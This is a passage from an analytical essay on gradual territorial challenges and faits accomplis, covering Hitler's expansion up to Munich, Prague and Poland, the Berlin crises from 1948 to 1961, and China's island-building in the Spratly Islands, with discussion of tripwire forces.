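In 1934 Mussolini had been the only leader willing to move troops to defend Austria against Germany, but by 1938 he had come over to Germany's side and no longer objected to a takeover. When Dollfuss's successor, Kurt Schuschnigg, called a referendum on Austrian independence that March, Hitler forced him to resign and sent in the army on 12 March. Nobody fired on the troops, and large crowds cheered them. Britain protested about the method. Goddard notes that British leaders had been willing to accept a union reached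 through "appropriate" procedures, so they could hardly object to the result.

About three million German speakers lived in Czechoslovakia's Sudetenland, which also contained most of the country's border defences. Blomberg had compared these defences to France's Maginot Line fortifications and warned Hitler that they would gravely hamper an attack. Hitler declared that the Sudetenland was his last territorial demand in Europe. The British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, flew to Germany three times to negotiate. On 30 September 1938, at Munich, the leaders of Germany, Italy, Britain and France agreed that Germany would occupy the area over the next ten days.

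The Czechs were excluded from the talks. They stood to lose their defences, but Britain and France, which would not suffer the loss directly, decided whether to accept it. This problem is common when the defender is an ally of the state under pressure. The i in Maass's inequality is then the ally's estimate of the loss, which may be far smaller than the victim's.

Munich is a weaker example of salami tactics than it first appears. Hitler demanded land and other governments handed it over, which is open coercion, not a fait accompli, by Maass's definition. The small slice was also, in effect, Britain and France's choice rather than Hitler's. He had talked in November 1937 of a descent on the Czechs with "lightning speed", and in the summer of 1938 his army prepared to invade the whole country. Britain and France offered him the borderlands to head off that invasion.

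### How self-determination covered each step

Hitler justified these steps with principles that British politicians already held. In 1936 he appealed to equality, since other countries could station soldiers wherever they liked on their own soil. For Austria and the Sudetenland he appealed to national self-determination, the right of a people to choose its own state. The victors of 1918 had championed this principle and then denied it to millions of German speakers. According to a review of histories of the period in The New York Review of Books, there was a broad consensus in Britain by 1933 that Versailles should be revised rather than enforced. Works such as John Maynard Keynes's *The Economic Consequences of the Peace* (1919) had helped create that consensus.

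Goddard argues that in Britain this language suggested that Germany would accept the limits of a reformed European order, left opponents of appeasement with little to say, and appealed to the British picture of their country as liberal and democratic. It also suggested where Germany would stop, because a claim to unite Germans would be met once they were all inside Germany. Each step therefore seemed to leave fewer to come. In Maass's terms, this kept down x, the further losses the defender expected.

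British officials had some idea of what Germany wanted next. In 1934 Eric Phipps, the ambassador in Berlin, listed Germany's aims as union with Austria, changes to the eastern frontiers, an outlet to the south or east, and some colonies. By 1936 officials were suggesting that Germany be allowed to annex Memel and Danzig, two Baltic ports it had lost after the First World War. They did not know whether Hitler would be satisfied once he had everything on such a list, the kind of uncertainty that Powell's model describes.

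Goddard criticises British leaders for trusting Hitler's statements, which were easy to make, while discounting his actions. But she also points out that conquest and rearmament are ambiguous evidence. A leader who wanted only to undo Versailles would also have entered the Rhineland. Hitler's speeches did little to resolve the ambiguity, because a leader who wanted to dominate Europe had every reason to give the same speeches. British leaders needed to see him do something that a leader with limited aims would not do.

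### Prague and the guarantee to Poland

German troops occupied Prague on 15 March 1939, and Hitler made the Czech lands a German protectorate. He could no longer justify expansion as uniting Germans, because the Czechs were not Germans and had not asked to join Germany. The occupation also cast doubt on the earlier steps, since uniting Germans had probably never been the limit of his aims. On 31 March Chamberlain announced that Britain would support Poland if Germany threatened its independence.

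Goddard dates Britain's change of mind earlier, to the autumn of 1938. She argues that after Munich Hitler stopped appealing to shared principles and began to speak of German might. In her account, British leaders responded before he took any more territory. On 7 November the cabinet agreed to expand rearmament as well as speed it up, and it began planning for a heavy bomber force. By January it had committed to a much larger army for use in France. In February Chamberlain publicly promised cooperation if anyone threatened France's vital interests. Goddard suggests that without this change the seizure of Prague might have looked like one more limited and ambiguous step.

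Her dates are hard to dismiss, but nearly all of these measures concerned the defence of Britain and France. Further east, Britain had offered at Munich to join an international guarantee of Czechoslovakia's new borders, and in October ministers told Parliament that they felt morally bound by it. But when Germany occupied Prague, Chamberlain said the guarantee no longer applied because Slovakia's declaration of independence had ended the state it covered. Most likely, ministers had become much more suspicious by the winter, and the occupation of Prague persuaded them to give an eastern European country a pledge they were prepared to fight for.

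The guarantee to Poland was also an attempt to stop further salami tactics. It covered Polish independence but not every stretch of the frontier, which could have encouraged Hitler to take Danzig and stop there. But Chamberlain promised help if Poland thought a threat serious enough to resist with its own forces. The Poles, rather than British ministers, would therefore decide whether each small step was worth a war, but this also left much of Britain's choice between war and peace to another government.

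The British and French guarantee to Poland did not deter Hitler. In August 1939 he told his commanders that he had seen the British and French leaders at Munich and did not expect them to fight. This suggests that earlier concessions had weakened the guarantee. The non-aggression pact he signed with the Soviet Union that month also mattered, because it removed the only great power that could have helped Poland directly. Germany invaded on 1 September, and Britain and France declared war two days later.

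### Did Hitler follow a plan?

Hitler's conference of 5 November 1937 is the most disputed piece of evidence. He met Blomberg, the foreign minister and the heads of the army, navy and air force, and asked them to treat what he said as his political testament. According to Hossbach, he told them that Germany needed more living space in Europe and could get it only by force. He named three situations in which he would act:

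- The first was the period from 1943 to 1945, after which he expected other countries' rearmament to reduce Germany's advantage.
- The second was a domestic crisis in France severe enough to tie down its army.
- The third was a war between France and another country, probably Italy, which he thought possible as early as the summer of 1938.

In either of the last two situations, Hitler would move against the Czechs at once. If war came, he would first aim to overthrow Czechoslovakia and Austria at the same time. He believed that Britain, and probably France too, had "already tacitly written off the Czechs".

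The Nuremberg judges, who tried the surviving German leaders after the war, treated the conference as proof of a plan. They concluded in their judgment, reproduced on the history site PHDN, that the moves against Austria, Czechoslovakia and Poland "had all been accomplished according to plan". They also cited a November 1939 speech in which Hitler told his commanders, "The decision to strike was always in me."

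The British historian A. J. P. Taylor rejected this view in *The Origins of the Second World War* (1961). He argued that Hitler's foreign policy was much like that of earlier German leaders and that Hitler took the chances other governments gave him. He saw the conference as mostly a manoeuvre over rearmament. There is some support for this in Wright and Stafford's *A Blueprint for World War*, which shows that the service chiefs had asked for the meeting because a steel shortage was holding up their programmes. The head of the navy, Erich Raeder, also claimed in his memoirs that Hermann Göring had told him the speech was meant to make the army rearm faster, as Blaine Taylor recounts for the Warfare History Network. But Raeder is a poor witness, because the Nuremberg tribunal had convicted him of planning aggressive war and he had good reason to say that he never took the speech literally.

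Later events are better evidence for A. J. P. Taylor's view. None of Hitler's three situations came about. He took Austria in peacetime, after Schuschnigg surprised him by calling a referendum, and without taking Czechoslovakia at the same time. At Munich he accepted an offer he had not planned for.

The generals' reactions count against A. J. P. Taylor, because they clearly thought that Hitler might mean what he said. Blomberg and the head of the army, Werner von Fritsch, warned repeatedly that Germany must not have Britain and France as enemies. Fritsch had already ordered a study of how to overcome the Czech fortifications, and he offered to cancel his leave, though Hitler told him that war was not that close. In *The Pity of Peace*, Ferguson (2006) accepts Taylor's low opinion of the Western governments but thinks Taylor "erred profoundly" in likening Hitler's foreign policy to that of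 his predecessors.

The two accounts contradict each other less than the argument suggests. Hitler seems to have had a fixed intention to expand by force but no fixed timetable. In the same speech of November 1939, he said he had decided under pressure to attack in the east first. Such a challenger is especially hard for a defender to read because each step has its own local cause. Someone studying the Austrian referendum or the Sudeten Germans' complaints in isolation could explain either one well without assuming a larger aim.

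### Did Britain misjudge him or play for time?

Ripsman and Levy (2008), in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time*, argue that Britain made concessions mainly to gain time to rearm and find allies. They distinguish this aim from resolving grievances and from freeing a state to deal with a greater threat. In their account, British leaders understood the German threat and expected to have to face it. These leaders believed that the balance of power had already moved in Germany's favour by 1936 and that rearmament would reverse this by the end of the decade. In the traditional view, by contrast, Chamberlain was naive and thought he could satisfy Hitler by meeting his grievances.

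Britain was unready for war. A secret committee had named Germany the "ultimate potential enemy" in February 1934, but in late 1938 Britain could still send no more than two divisions to France. Waiting did improve its air defences. By 1939 it had more fighters and a chain of radar stations to detect German bombers.

Barros, Imlay and colleagues (2009) debated this argument in *Correspondence*, in the same journal, and Goddard later challenged it with evidence about what Britain did with the time. Before Munich, Britain rearmed at a fraction of the level it could have managed. From 1937 Chamberlain's cabinet deliberately avoided alliances and other measures that might make Germany feel insecure. When policy did harden, in the winter of 1938–39, Britain's strategic position was if anything worse than before. Czechoslovakia was no longer a useful ally, and the ratio of British to German forces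 had improved little. The timing of this change is hard to explain if ministers had simply been waiting until Britain was strong enough.

Chamberlain's caution over alliances does not show that he trusted Hitler, because a government playing for time would also try not to alarm its rival. Keeping rearmament small is harder to explain as playing for time, because it wasted the time that the concessions were supposed to gain. Goddard also finds that the cabinet said little about the military balance when it changed course, although it had worried about the balance for years. A new view of Hitler explains that better than a calculation that Britain was now ready.

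*When states appease (2014)* offers a third explanation: Chamberlain wanted to reduce the German danger without giving up the domestic spending that his party and its voters wanted. This would explain why Britain rearmed, but only to a limited extent. All three motives could also have led people in the same government to support the same concession. Military planners might have wanted time, while Chamberlain hoped for a lasting peace and his party worried about the cost.

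Hitler's timetable gives the buying-time argument some support. He too thought that other countries' rearmament would eventually overtake Germany's, though several years later than the British expected. But that gave him a reason to hurry, and the territory he gained also made Germany stronger. In 1937 he had calculated that taking Austria and Czechoslovakia would give Germany shorter frontiers, enough people to form about twelve new divisions, and food for five to six million, provided it drove out three million of the inhabitants. Winston Churchill later wrote that Hitler could "easily" have been stopped in 1938. Peden's *Churchill, Chamberlain and Appeasement* points out that Churchill was restating the case he had made against appeasement at the time, and "easily" is hard to square with two British divisions. But because there was no war in 1938, Germany got the Czech fortifications without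 having to fight for them.

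## West Berlin from 1948 to 1961, a position that was held

When the Soviet Union began to put pressure on Berlin in 1948, the American diplomat Robert Murphy warned that withdrawing would be a "Munich of 1948", according to a history excerpted by Dickinson College. Berlin was much harder to defend than Czechoslovakia had been. It lay about 100 miles inside the Soviet occupation zone of Germany and was itself divided among the four victors of the war. About two million people lived in the American, British and French sectors, which became West Berlin, and the Red Army could have overrun the garrison there quickly. Yet the Western powers were still in the city in 1961, after thirteen years of intermittent pressure. They had lost a good deal by then, mostly in places and on points they had never clearly promised to defend.

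### The blockade and the airlift

In November 1945 the four powers agreed in writing on three air corridors between Berlin and the western zones. They had signed nothing comparable for the roads and railways, and the Soviets began restricting access there. From 1 April 1948 they insisted on checking the passengers and freight on Western military trains. General Lucius Clay, the American military governor, sent a train with armed guards to test the Soviets. They switched it onto a siding, which left the guards with nobody to shoot at, and after a few days the train went back.

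In June 1948 the Western powers introduced a new currency in their zones and then in their sectors of Berlin, without Soviet consent. Just before midnight on 23 June, the Soviet sector stopped supplying the western sectors with electricity. The next day, according to the University of Birmingham's *Cold War History*, Soviet officials reported "technical difficulties" on every road, railway and waterway into the city. Like the halt in supplies that made the French leave the Aosta Valley in 1945, the blockade did little harm at first, so the Western governments would have had to decide for themselves how hungry Berlin had to get before they went to war.

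Some American officials thought the position indefensible and considered leaving. Clay wanted to send an armed convoy up the Autobahn. But the Soviets could have blown up a bridge or parked tanks across the road, forcing the convoy's commander to open fire or turn round, which is the usual handicap of compellence. President Truman and his Secretary of State, George Marshall, chose to supply the city by air instead.

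The Soviets could not physically block an air corridor, so they could stop an unarmed transport only by shooting it down in airspace they had agreed to leave open. Schelling borrows the idea of the "last clear chance" from accident law, which blames whoever could still have avoided the collision when the other party no longer could. In strategy, he argues, the advantage often goes to the side that leaves this last chance to its opponent. The convoy would have left it to Clay, whereas the airlift left it to the Soviets. Soviet fighters sometimes flew dangerously close to the transports but never shot one down.

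The United States also sent B-29 bombers, the type that had dropped the atomic bombs on Japan, to British airfields. The National Interest's *A Berlin Strategy* doubts that Truman would have used atomic weapons over the loss of a transport plane, but the Soviets had to consider the possibility.

A blockade works by letting hardship build up, so the airlift also had to deliver enough to prevent that. Planners estimated the city's minimum need at roughly 4,500 tons a day, and few people expected aircraft to carry that much through a winter. By April 1949 they were carrying nearly 8,000 tons a day. *To Save a City*, a history of the operation, gives a total of 2.3 million tons over fifteen months. Meanwhile the Western powers had cut off their own deliveries to the Soviet zone, so prolonging the blockade hurt the Soviets too. The Soviets lifted it on 12 May 1949 in return for little more than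 a meeting of foreign ministers.

The airlift was expensive, and about a hundred people died in accidents, but it risked a war only if the Soviets chose to shoot. It also left some Soviet gains in place. By the end of 1948 Berlin had two city governments, because Communists had driven the elected assembly out of its building in the Soviet sector and set up their own administration.

### Gaining ground without firing

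Most research on crises treats them as contests in coercion, in which each side tries to prove that it is more willing to fight. In *Advancing without Attacking*, Dan Altman (2018) argues that states often also, or instead, look for moves that gain something or put pressure on the opponent without unambiguously using force. He tests this account on the 1948–49 Berlin crisis and finds that it explains the course of events best.

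Each government in Berlin had a line that it expected the other not to cross, and nearly every important move worked around one of these lines. The West introduced its currency without Soviet consent. The Soviets closed the roads without attacking anyone, and the West then flew over the roadblocks instead of breaking through them. According to *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (Altman, 2015), faits accomplis are most likely where such a line has a gap or a gray area. The West's rights to road and rail access were unwritten, which left such a gap.

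Threats still mattered. If Soviet commanders had believed that they could shoot down transports without risking a war, the air corridors would have been no safer than the roads. The blockade was itself a Soviet attempt to coerce the Western governments into either changing their policy in Germany or leaving the city. Threats seem to have limited what each side dared to do, and the two sides competed within those limits.

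### The 1958 ultimatum and the papers at the checkpoint

On 27 November 1958 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, gave the Western powers six months to agree to make West Berlin a demilitarised "free city". Otherwise he would hand control of the access routes to East Germany, which none of them recognised.

Khrushchev could carry out his threat to give East Germany control of the access routes without stopping a single truck. East German guards would simply replace the Soviet soldiers and ask for the same papers. Western drivers who complied would help establish East Germany's authority over the road, and East Germany could later change the rules. If they refused, the West would be cutting off its own traffic to the city. John Foster Dulles, the American Secretary of State, suggested that drivers might treat the guards as agents of the Soviet Union. This was an ingenious way to avoid fighting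 over who checked the papers, but it alarmed the West German government, which could see where a series of such concessions might lead.

Inspections caused similar trouble. Western soldiers would identify themselves at Soviet checkpoints but would not let the guards search their vehicles, since letting a guard look inside even one truck would have set a precedent for the next convoy. In February 1959 the Soviets held a small American convoy at Marienborn for more than two days over such a refusal.

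Khrushchev wanted the Americans to be the ones who had to use force. In 1959 he told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the United States sent tanks to Berlin they would burn, and that Soviet rockets would then fly automatically. His colleagues around the table repeated the word "automatically". Schelling also passes on a story in which Khrushchev, reminded that Berlin isn't worth a war to him either, replies, "but you are the ones that have to cross a frontier."

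Khrushchev, however, gave up much of the advantage of moving gradually by setting a deadline. If the Western powers did nothing, he would have to act or let the date pass. He let it pass in May 1959, while the foreign ministers were meeting in Geneva. After a planned summit collapsed in 1960, he waited for a new American president. In June 1961 he gave John F. Kennedy until the end of the year, but he dropped that deadline too in October.

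### What Kennedy promised, and the Wall

In a television address on 25 July 1961, Kennedy committed the United States to three essentials: keeping Western forces in West Berlin, keeping access to it open, and protecting the freedom of its people. He asked Congress for another $3.25 billion for defence. He made no promise about the eastern sector or about movement between the two halves of Berlin, although the four powers were supposed to be jointly responsible for the whole city.

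East Germany's most urgent problem was that its people were leaving. More than two and a half million had gone since 1949, many through West Berlin. On 13 August East German police and soldiers strung barbed wire along the sector boundary, keeping to their own side, and within days they began adding concrete blocks. They left about a dozen crossing points open at first, then cut these to seven ten days later. Western convoys still reached the city and the garrison stayed, so the East Germans had closed the eastern sector without violating any of Kennedy's three essentials.

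It is unclear whether the Soviets and East Germans were the challengers when they built the wall. They took away a freedom Berliners had been using and overrode the city's four-power status. But they took no territory from the West, and they were trying to save a state that was losing its workforce. The wall served their purposes in place of a much more dangerous attempt to push the Western powers out.

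Schelling thinks the Soviets probably expected the West to choose the more lenient reading of its obligations. He suggests the Wall might not have gone up if the United States had somehow obliged itself to knock it down by force. That seems optimistic. East Germany could hardly have survived for long with the border open, and if American soldiers had flattened the wire, the East Germans could have put up more a hundred yards further back. The Americans would then have had to invade the eastern sector or admit that they could not stop the Wall.

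Schelling is more persuasive about how the Wall hurt the United States. Some people had expected the Americans to act, and their disappointment did some damage even though no explicit pledge covered the eastern sector. American officials had to argue afterwards that they had lost nothing that was rightfully theirs, and Schelling says they did not fully persuade people. He thinks the embarrassment would have been smaller if Washington had foreseen the Wall and said in advance that it had no duty to oppose it. West Berlin's mayor, Willy Brandt, wrote to Kennedy warning of a crisis of confidence. Kennedy responded by sending Vice President Lyndon Johnson to the city, along with 1,500 soldiers who drove in on the Autobahn. The soldiers made no real difference to the military balance, but they showed that the road was open and that the Americans meant to stay.

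### Tanks at Checkpoint Charlie

In October another argument about papers brought American and Soviet tanks face to face. On the 22nd, Allan Lightner, the senior American diplomat in West Berlin, was on his way to the theatre in the eastern sector when East German guards stopped him at Checkpoint Charlie, the crossing point for Allied personnel, and asked for his papers. He refused to show them because the United States held that only Soviet officials could control Allied movement within the city. American soldiers then escorted his car through. Clay, who had returned as Kennedy's personal representative, sent more cars across with armed escorts and brought up tanks.

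Soviet tanks arrived on 27 October. About ten tanks on each side faced one another roughly 100 yards apart for some sixteen hours. Kennedy and Khrushchev communicated through a private channel. The next morning a Soviet tank backed off a few yards, then an American one did the same, and they took turns until the street was clear. Moving in small steps made the retreat easier, because neither side had to trust the other to match more than a few yards of withdrawal.

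Clay believed he had forced the Soviets to show that they, not the East Germans, were in charge of East Berlin. But the East German guards remained at the crossing, and British civilian officials had already been showing them their papers. The United States had risked a clash over a document check in the sector Kennedy had left off his list. After that, the Western powers did little to challenge East German control of the boundary, and the Soviets left West Berlin alone.

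### Did the garrison keep the Soviets out?

Schelling attributes West Berlin's survival to its garrison, which he puts at 7,000 Americans among some 12,000 Allied troops. He asks what such a small force could do against the Red Army and answers, "Bluntly, they can die." Their deaths would leave the United States no graceful way out. The troops were also packed into an area so small that nobody could ignore even a minor encroachment. In his account, the threat was to start fighting that might get out of control, and he does not claim that anyone knew how the United States would respond.

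Reiter and Poast (2021) reject this explanation in *The Truth About Tripwires*. They define a tripwire as a force too small to affect the local balance of power, and they doubt that soldiers' deaths reliably draw their country into a war. German submarines attacked two American destroyers in October 1941, killing 126 men, but President Roosevelt ordered no retaliation. After American peacekeepers died in Beirut in 1983 and in Mogadishu in 1993, the United States eventually withdrew its forces. An attacker who expects a response may still go ahead, hoping to seize the territory quickly and make the conquest too difficult to reverse.

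Reiter and Poast use archives that Schelling could not have seen. These indicate that neither Stalin in 1948 nor Khrushchev in the 1950s and early 1960s intended to invade West Berlin. Soviet and East German officials discussed refugees, recognition and closing the access routes, but not an invasion, even as a contingency. In the summer of 1961 they worried about whether they could deter NATO. Reiter and Poast conclude that the garrison did not deter an attack, because none was planned.

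That goes a little further than the evidence allows. If a garrison makes an attack obviously unattractive, officials may never discuss one. The archives weaken Schelling's case considerably by removing his best-known success, but they don't show what the Soviets would have planned if West Berlin had had no foreign troops. American leaders also don't seem to have wanted the garrison to commit them to fight. In both the 1958–59 and 1961 crises, Washington took steps to make the deaths of its soldiers less likely because it feared being dragged into a war over the city.

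Reiter and Poast's main evidence comes from Korea. In March 1949 the North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung, asked Stalin to support an invasion of the South, and Stalin asked how many American troops were there. Kim, who put the South Korean army at 60,000, said there were as many as 20,000 Americans. Stalin refused. By that autumn the North Koreans estimated that between 500 and 2,400 Americans remained, and in April 1950 Stalin agreed, insisting on a quick war so that the Americans "should not have time to come to their senses".

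The comparison is useful because the country and the leaders are the same, and the records show Stalin asking about American troops. But in between, the Soviet Union had also tested an atomic bomb and the Communists had won the Chinese civil war. Reiter and Poast claim only that the troop reduction helped make Stalin confident of a quick victory, not that it was both necessary and sufficient to cause the invasion. The few hundred Americans left in 1950 were also a much weaker tripwire than the thousands of soldiers in Berlin.

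A tripwire may work better against a smaller seizure than against an attempt to conquer all of South Korea. Altman (2018), in *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence in the 21st Century?*, argues that tripwires are often the best tool for deterring faits accomplis and cites West Berlin as the precedent. An attacker may think a whole country is worth killing a few hundred Americans for, but is less likely to think so of a street or a village. If soldiers are standing there, the attacker may also be unable to take it without a fight.

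Steinstücken, a tiny exclave of West Berlin surrounded by East German territory, shows this on a small scale. Schelling mentions some jockeying over whether the American commitment covered it. In September 1961 Clay flew in by helicopter, and the United States then kept a few military policemen there. East Germany never took the exclave. A few marines aboard a grounded Philippine ship, the BRP Sierra Madre, perform a similar role in the South China Sea. Throughout the Berlin crises, the Soviets and East Germans applied pressure mostly on the roads and in the eastern sector, where they could make gains without pushing past Western soldiers.

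### How the public and allies respond to tripwires

Several researchers have used survey experiments to test whether attacks on soldiers make the public want to fight. In a vignette experiment, participants read versions of a short scenario that differ in only one or two details, such as whether American soldiers have died. In a conjoint experiment, researchers vary many details at random and estimate how much each one changes people's answers.

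In the earlier experiments that Reiter and Poast review, researchers asked how people judge a leader who does not carry out a threat. Michael Tomz found that Americans disapproved more of a president who backed down if they had read that 20 Americans died in the initial fighting. Graeme Davies and Robert Johns found a similar effect in Britain with the deaths of four combat pilots. These results give tripwires some support, but people who disapprove of a broken threat may not want a war.

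*Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments* (Musgrave and Ward, 2021) examined intervention more directly. In two experiments, attacks on troops stationed abroad raised Americans' support for escalation only modestly, and the increase seemed to reflect a desire for revenge more than concern for the country's reputation. *The tripwire effect* (Musgrave and Ward, 2023) used conjoint and vignette experiments and concluded that the effect was at best "far weaker" than many analysts and policymakers assume.

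An experiment described in an article excerpted in Hot Air's *How do we know if U.S. troops in South Korea are a viable tripwire?* (2018) found that Americans were about 3 percentage points more likely to support defending a country if they read that tens of thousands of American troops were stationed there. A few thousand troops had about the same effect. An alliance treaty added about 5 points, as did approval by the United Nations Security Council. The experiment didn't test the effect of troops being killed, so it can't settle the argument about tripwires. It does suggest that a small force adds about as much public support as a large one, though neither adds much.

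Deaths can also turn people against a war once it is under way. *Losing on the Home Front* used the timing of surveys of 26,776 people in nine countries with troops in Afghanistan, and found that battlefield deaths increased public demand for withdrawal. Deaths among tripwire troops are supposed to increase support for fighting at the start of a conflict, so a government might gain that support briefly and lose it as casualties mounted.

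The experiments test only the part of Schelling's argument that concerns public opinion. Public anger would make it harder for a president to retreat, but the risk of escalation in Berlin came at least as much from the fighting itself. Soldiers under attack shoot back, and the two armies may already be fighting before public opinion has any effect. A weak effect on opinion is therefore strong evidence against the claim that a few deaths would force a democracy into war, but much weaker evidence against the claim that an attacker could not be sure of keeping the fight small.

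Such deployments can also reassure allies. Blankenship and Lin-Greenberg (2018) argue in *Rethinking Reassurance* that stationing thousands of American soldiers in Poland would not be the best way to convince allies that the United States will defend them. They recommend replacing vulnerable ground troops with advanced unmanned weapons and offshore forces. Their later work, as described in APARC's *Reassurance and Deterrence in Asia*, holds that reassurance depends on both resolve and capability. A small garrison may show resolve while adding little capability. West Berliners nevertheless welcomed the 1,500 soldiers sent in August 1961, perhaps because they worried more about the Americans leaving than about American strength.

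More recent work examines whether such forces would survive the start of a war. *Visibility, Vulnerability, and First-Mover Incentives* (2026), a report from the Dutch international affairs institute Clingendael, finds that a visible NATO presence in the Baltic states strengthens the alliance's political credibility but increasingly makes the troops easy to find and destroy. This could encourage Russia to strike first and present NATO with a rapid fait accompli. The report recommends adding dispersed forces that are harder to detect while keeping some troops in plain view. West Berlin's garrison did not have that option, because everyone knew where it was and it could not hide without giving up the ground it was there to hold.

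## Island-building in the Spratly Islands

In the Spratly Islands, in the South China Sea, the challenger already occupied the disputed ground, whereas in West Berlin the defenders did. Between late 2013 and 2016, China turned seven reefs it held into artificial islands, three of them with runways roughly three kilometres long. Stopping the dredgers would have meant confronting Chinese ships beside a Chinese outpost, and nobody did so.

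### Who holds what, and what the law of the sea grants

The Spratlys are hundreds of small islands, rocks and reefs with no native population. China, Taiwan and Vietnam each claim all of them, while the Philippines, Malaysia and Brunei claim parts. *Countering Coercion in Maritime Asia*, a 2017 study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, counts 27 outposts held by Vietnam, nine by the Philippines, seven by China, five by Malaysia and one by Taiwan. China arrived last, in 1988, when the others had already taken all the larger islands, so it took six reefs and rocks, fighting a short naval battle with Vietnam in the process.

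Under the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, the maritime rights that come with a piece of land depend on its natural condition. An island that can support people or an economic life of its own gives its owner a territorial sea of up to 12 nautical miles, plus a continental shelf and an exclusive economic zone, which carry rights to the fish, oil and gas out to 200 nautical miles. A rock that can support neither brings only the territorial sea. A reef that is under water at high tide, called a low-tide elevation, brings nothing by itself, though a state can use one to extend a territorial sea that already reaches it. Piling sand on a reef doesn't change its status, and a wholly artificial island gets only a safety zone of 500 metres.

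Building therefore could not give China any legal rights, but it could provide a place to keep ships, aircraft and radar some 500 miles south of Hainan, its southernmost province.

### Mischief Reef and the fishermen's shelters

Mischief Reef is a low-tide elevation inside the Philippines' exclusive economic zone. China occupied it in 1994, and in 1995 the Philippines discovered several rough structures there. Chinese officials said the structures were shelters for fishermen. By 1998 Philippine reconnaissance crews could see China building military fortifications.

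The United States gave the Philippines limited support, and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) protested mildly. Malaysia, also an ASEAN member, was occupying reefs itself. Philippine officials reportedly felt "orphaned", and in 1999 their government ran the BRP Sierra Madre aground on nearby Second Thomas Shoal to serve as its own outpost.

The shelters were a probe of the kind Schelling describes. China could have removed them without much embarrassment, and it began fortifying the reef only after three years had passed without anyone forcing it to leave. The pretext was also plausible, because fishermen do work around these reefs.

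In 2002 China and ASEAN signed a declaration promising self-restraint, including not settling uninhabited reefs and islands. It was not legally binding and did not explicitly forbid governments from enlarging outposts they already had. All the claimants with outposts kept building after they signed or endorsed it, though China built comparatively little over the next decade.

### The small reefs, December 2013 to summer 2014

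Chinese planners were considering larger projects by then. In 2012 a state shipbuilder published computer images of an artificial island with a runway, a port and greenhouses, then removed them as "too sensitive". Chinese maritime experts later said groups had been drafting such plans for several years, but the government had held back to avoid controversy.

The work began with one dredger, the *Tianjing*, the largest in Asia. It grinds up the seabed and pumps the sand ashore through a floating pipe. The ship visited Cuarteron Reef in September 2013 and left without building anything. In December it started on Johnson South Reef while a Chinese naval vessel stood guard, and by early March 2014 the reef had a harbour and 27 acres of new land. By mid-June the ship had done the same at three more reefs.

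| Reef | Natural condition | Dredging began | New land by 2016 (acres) | Runway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson South | rock | December 2013 | 27 | none |
| Cuarteron | rock | March 2014 | 57 | none |
| Hughes | low-tide elevation | March 2014 | 19 | none |
| Gaven | rock | May or June 2014 | 37 | none |
| Fiery Cross | rock | August 2014 | 677 | 3,000 m |
| Subi | low-tide elevation | January 2015 | 976 | 3,250 m |
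| Mischief | low-tide elevation | January 2015 | 1,379 | 2,700 m |

These are CSIS's figures, with runway lengths rounded. The areas total about 3,170 acres, or nearly 13 square kilometres. The first four reefs make up less than 5 per cent of that.

Philippine aircraft saw dredgers in March 2014 while searching for the missing Malaysia Airlines flight MH370, though some reports suggest that officials knew about the work at Johnson South as early as the previous December. The Philippines sent its first protest on 4 April. It mentioned only Johnson South, although the *Tianjing* had finished work at Hughes the day before. Chinese officials replied that they were free to build on their own territory. In May the Philippines released aerial photographs and overestimated the new land at Johnson South by a factor of nearly three.

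President Benigno Aquino accused China of breaking the 2002 declaration but admitted that it was "not binding, not enforceable". On 16 June his foreign secretary, Albert del Rosario, proposed that all claimants stop building. In July the United States backed a voluntary freeze, under which governments could maintain their outposts but not fundamentally change their size or capabilities. Vietnam told China to stop building but would not promise to stop its own work.

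In early August a Chinese official called the activity "small and necessary construction", meant to improve living conditions, and dismissed reports of a planned airfield at Fiery Cross. ASEAN's regional forum opened on 8 August and largely ignored the proposed freeze. That day a commercial satellite photographed a dredger at work on Fiery Cross.

### The three large bases

By November at least six dredgers were at Fiery Cross, and the US Defense Department confirmed that China was working towards an airstrip. Satellite images no longer fitted the explanation that the work was meant to improve living conditions, and Chinese officials began to emphasise search and rescue. An officer at a conference in Beijing said the search for MH370 had shown that China lacked air power in the region. He acknowledged that Fiery Cross would also support radar and intelligence-gathering.

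Dredging at Subi and Mischief started in January 2015, with two dozen dredgers at Mischief alone. In March the foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that China was building "in our own yard". China gave its first detailed official explanation on 9 April, hours after the release of new satellite pictures. It cited weather forecasting, fisheries, environmental protection and safety at sea, and also mentioned "necessary defense". Later that month ASEAN's leaders said that land reclamation had "eroded trust and confidence", without naming China or asking anyone to stop.

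The US Navy took a CNN crew on a reconnaissance flight in May, and a Chinese naval dispatcher warned the aircraft off eight times. Nine days later, American officials said they had seen two mobile artillery pieces on one of the reefs. In June, China said it would soon finish reclaiming land at some outposts and then put up buildings. Wang told reporters in August that "China has stopped," but dredging continued at Mischief into September and at Subi into October, adding more than 100 acres. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2015) noted that new satellite images appeared to contradict the claims that dredging had stopped and that the construction was mainly for civilian purposes.

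President Xi Jinping gave the best-known of China's assurances at the White House on 25 September 2015. He said that the construction did not target any country and that "China does not intend to pursue militarization". CSIS notes that Xi described an intention, spoke only of the Spratlys and left militarization undefined, though people have often treated his statement as a promise. China's foreign ministry soon explained that a limited amount of military equipment for defence was consistent with the statement. China, the challenger, had left the kind of gap in its own assurance that a challenger finds in a defender's commitment.

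American officials spent months considering whether to send warships close to the reefs before the destroyer USS Lassen sailed within 12 nautical miles of Subi on 27 October. The US Navy calls such voyages freedom of navigation operations and uses them to show that the United States does not accept excessive claims to the sea. But the Lassen kept its fire-control radar off and flew no helicopters, as a warship does when passing through another country's territorial sea. Many observers took this as an accidental concession that Subi had one.

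Defense Secretary Ashton Carter explained the legal reasoning two months later. Subi lies close to Sandy Cay, which probably has a territorial sea that its owner could extend around Subi. The voyage challenged only China's demand that warships give notice or ask permission. The Lassen also passed Vietnamese and Philippine outposts without giving notice. One official said the aim was to assert American rights without "poking the Chinese in the eye". Chinese warships followed the Lassen and told it to leave but did not block it.

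None of this interrupted the building. Civilian aircraft landed at Fiery Cross in January 2016, and satellite images showed a high-frequency radar installation at Cuarteron soon afterwards. The first Chinese air force plane landed at Fiery Cross in April to collect three sick workers. When a second American destroyer passed the reef in May, the Chinese foreign ministry said the voyage further justified China's defence facilities.

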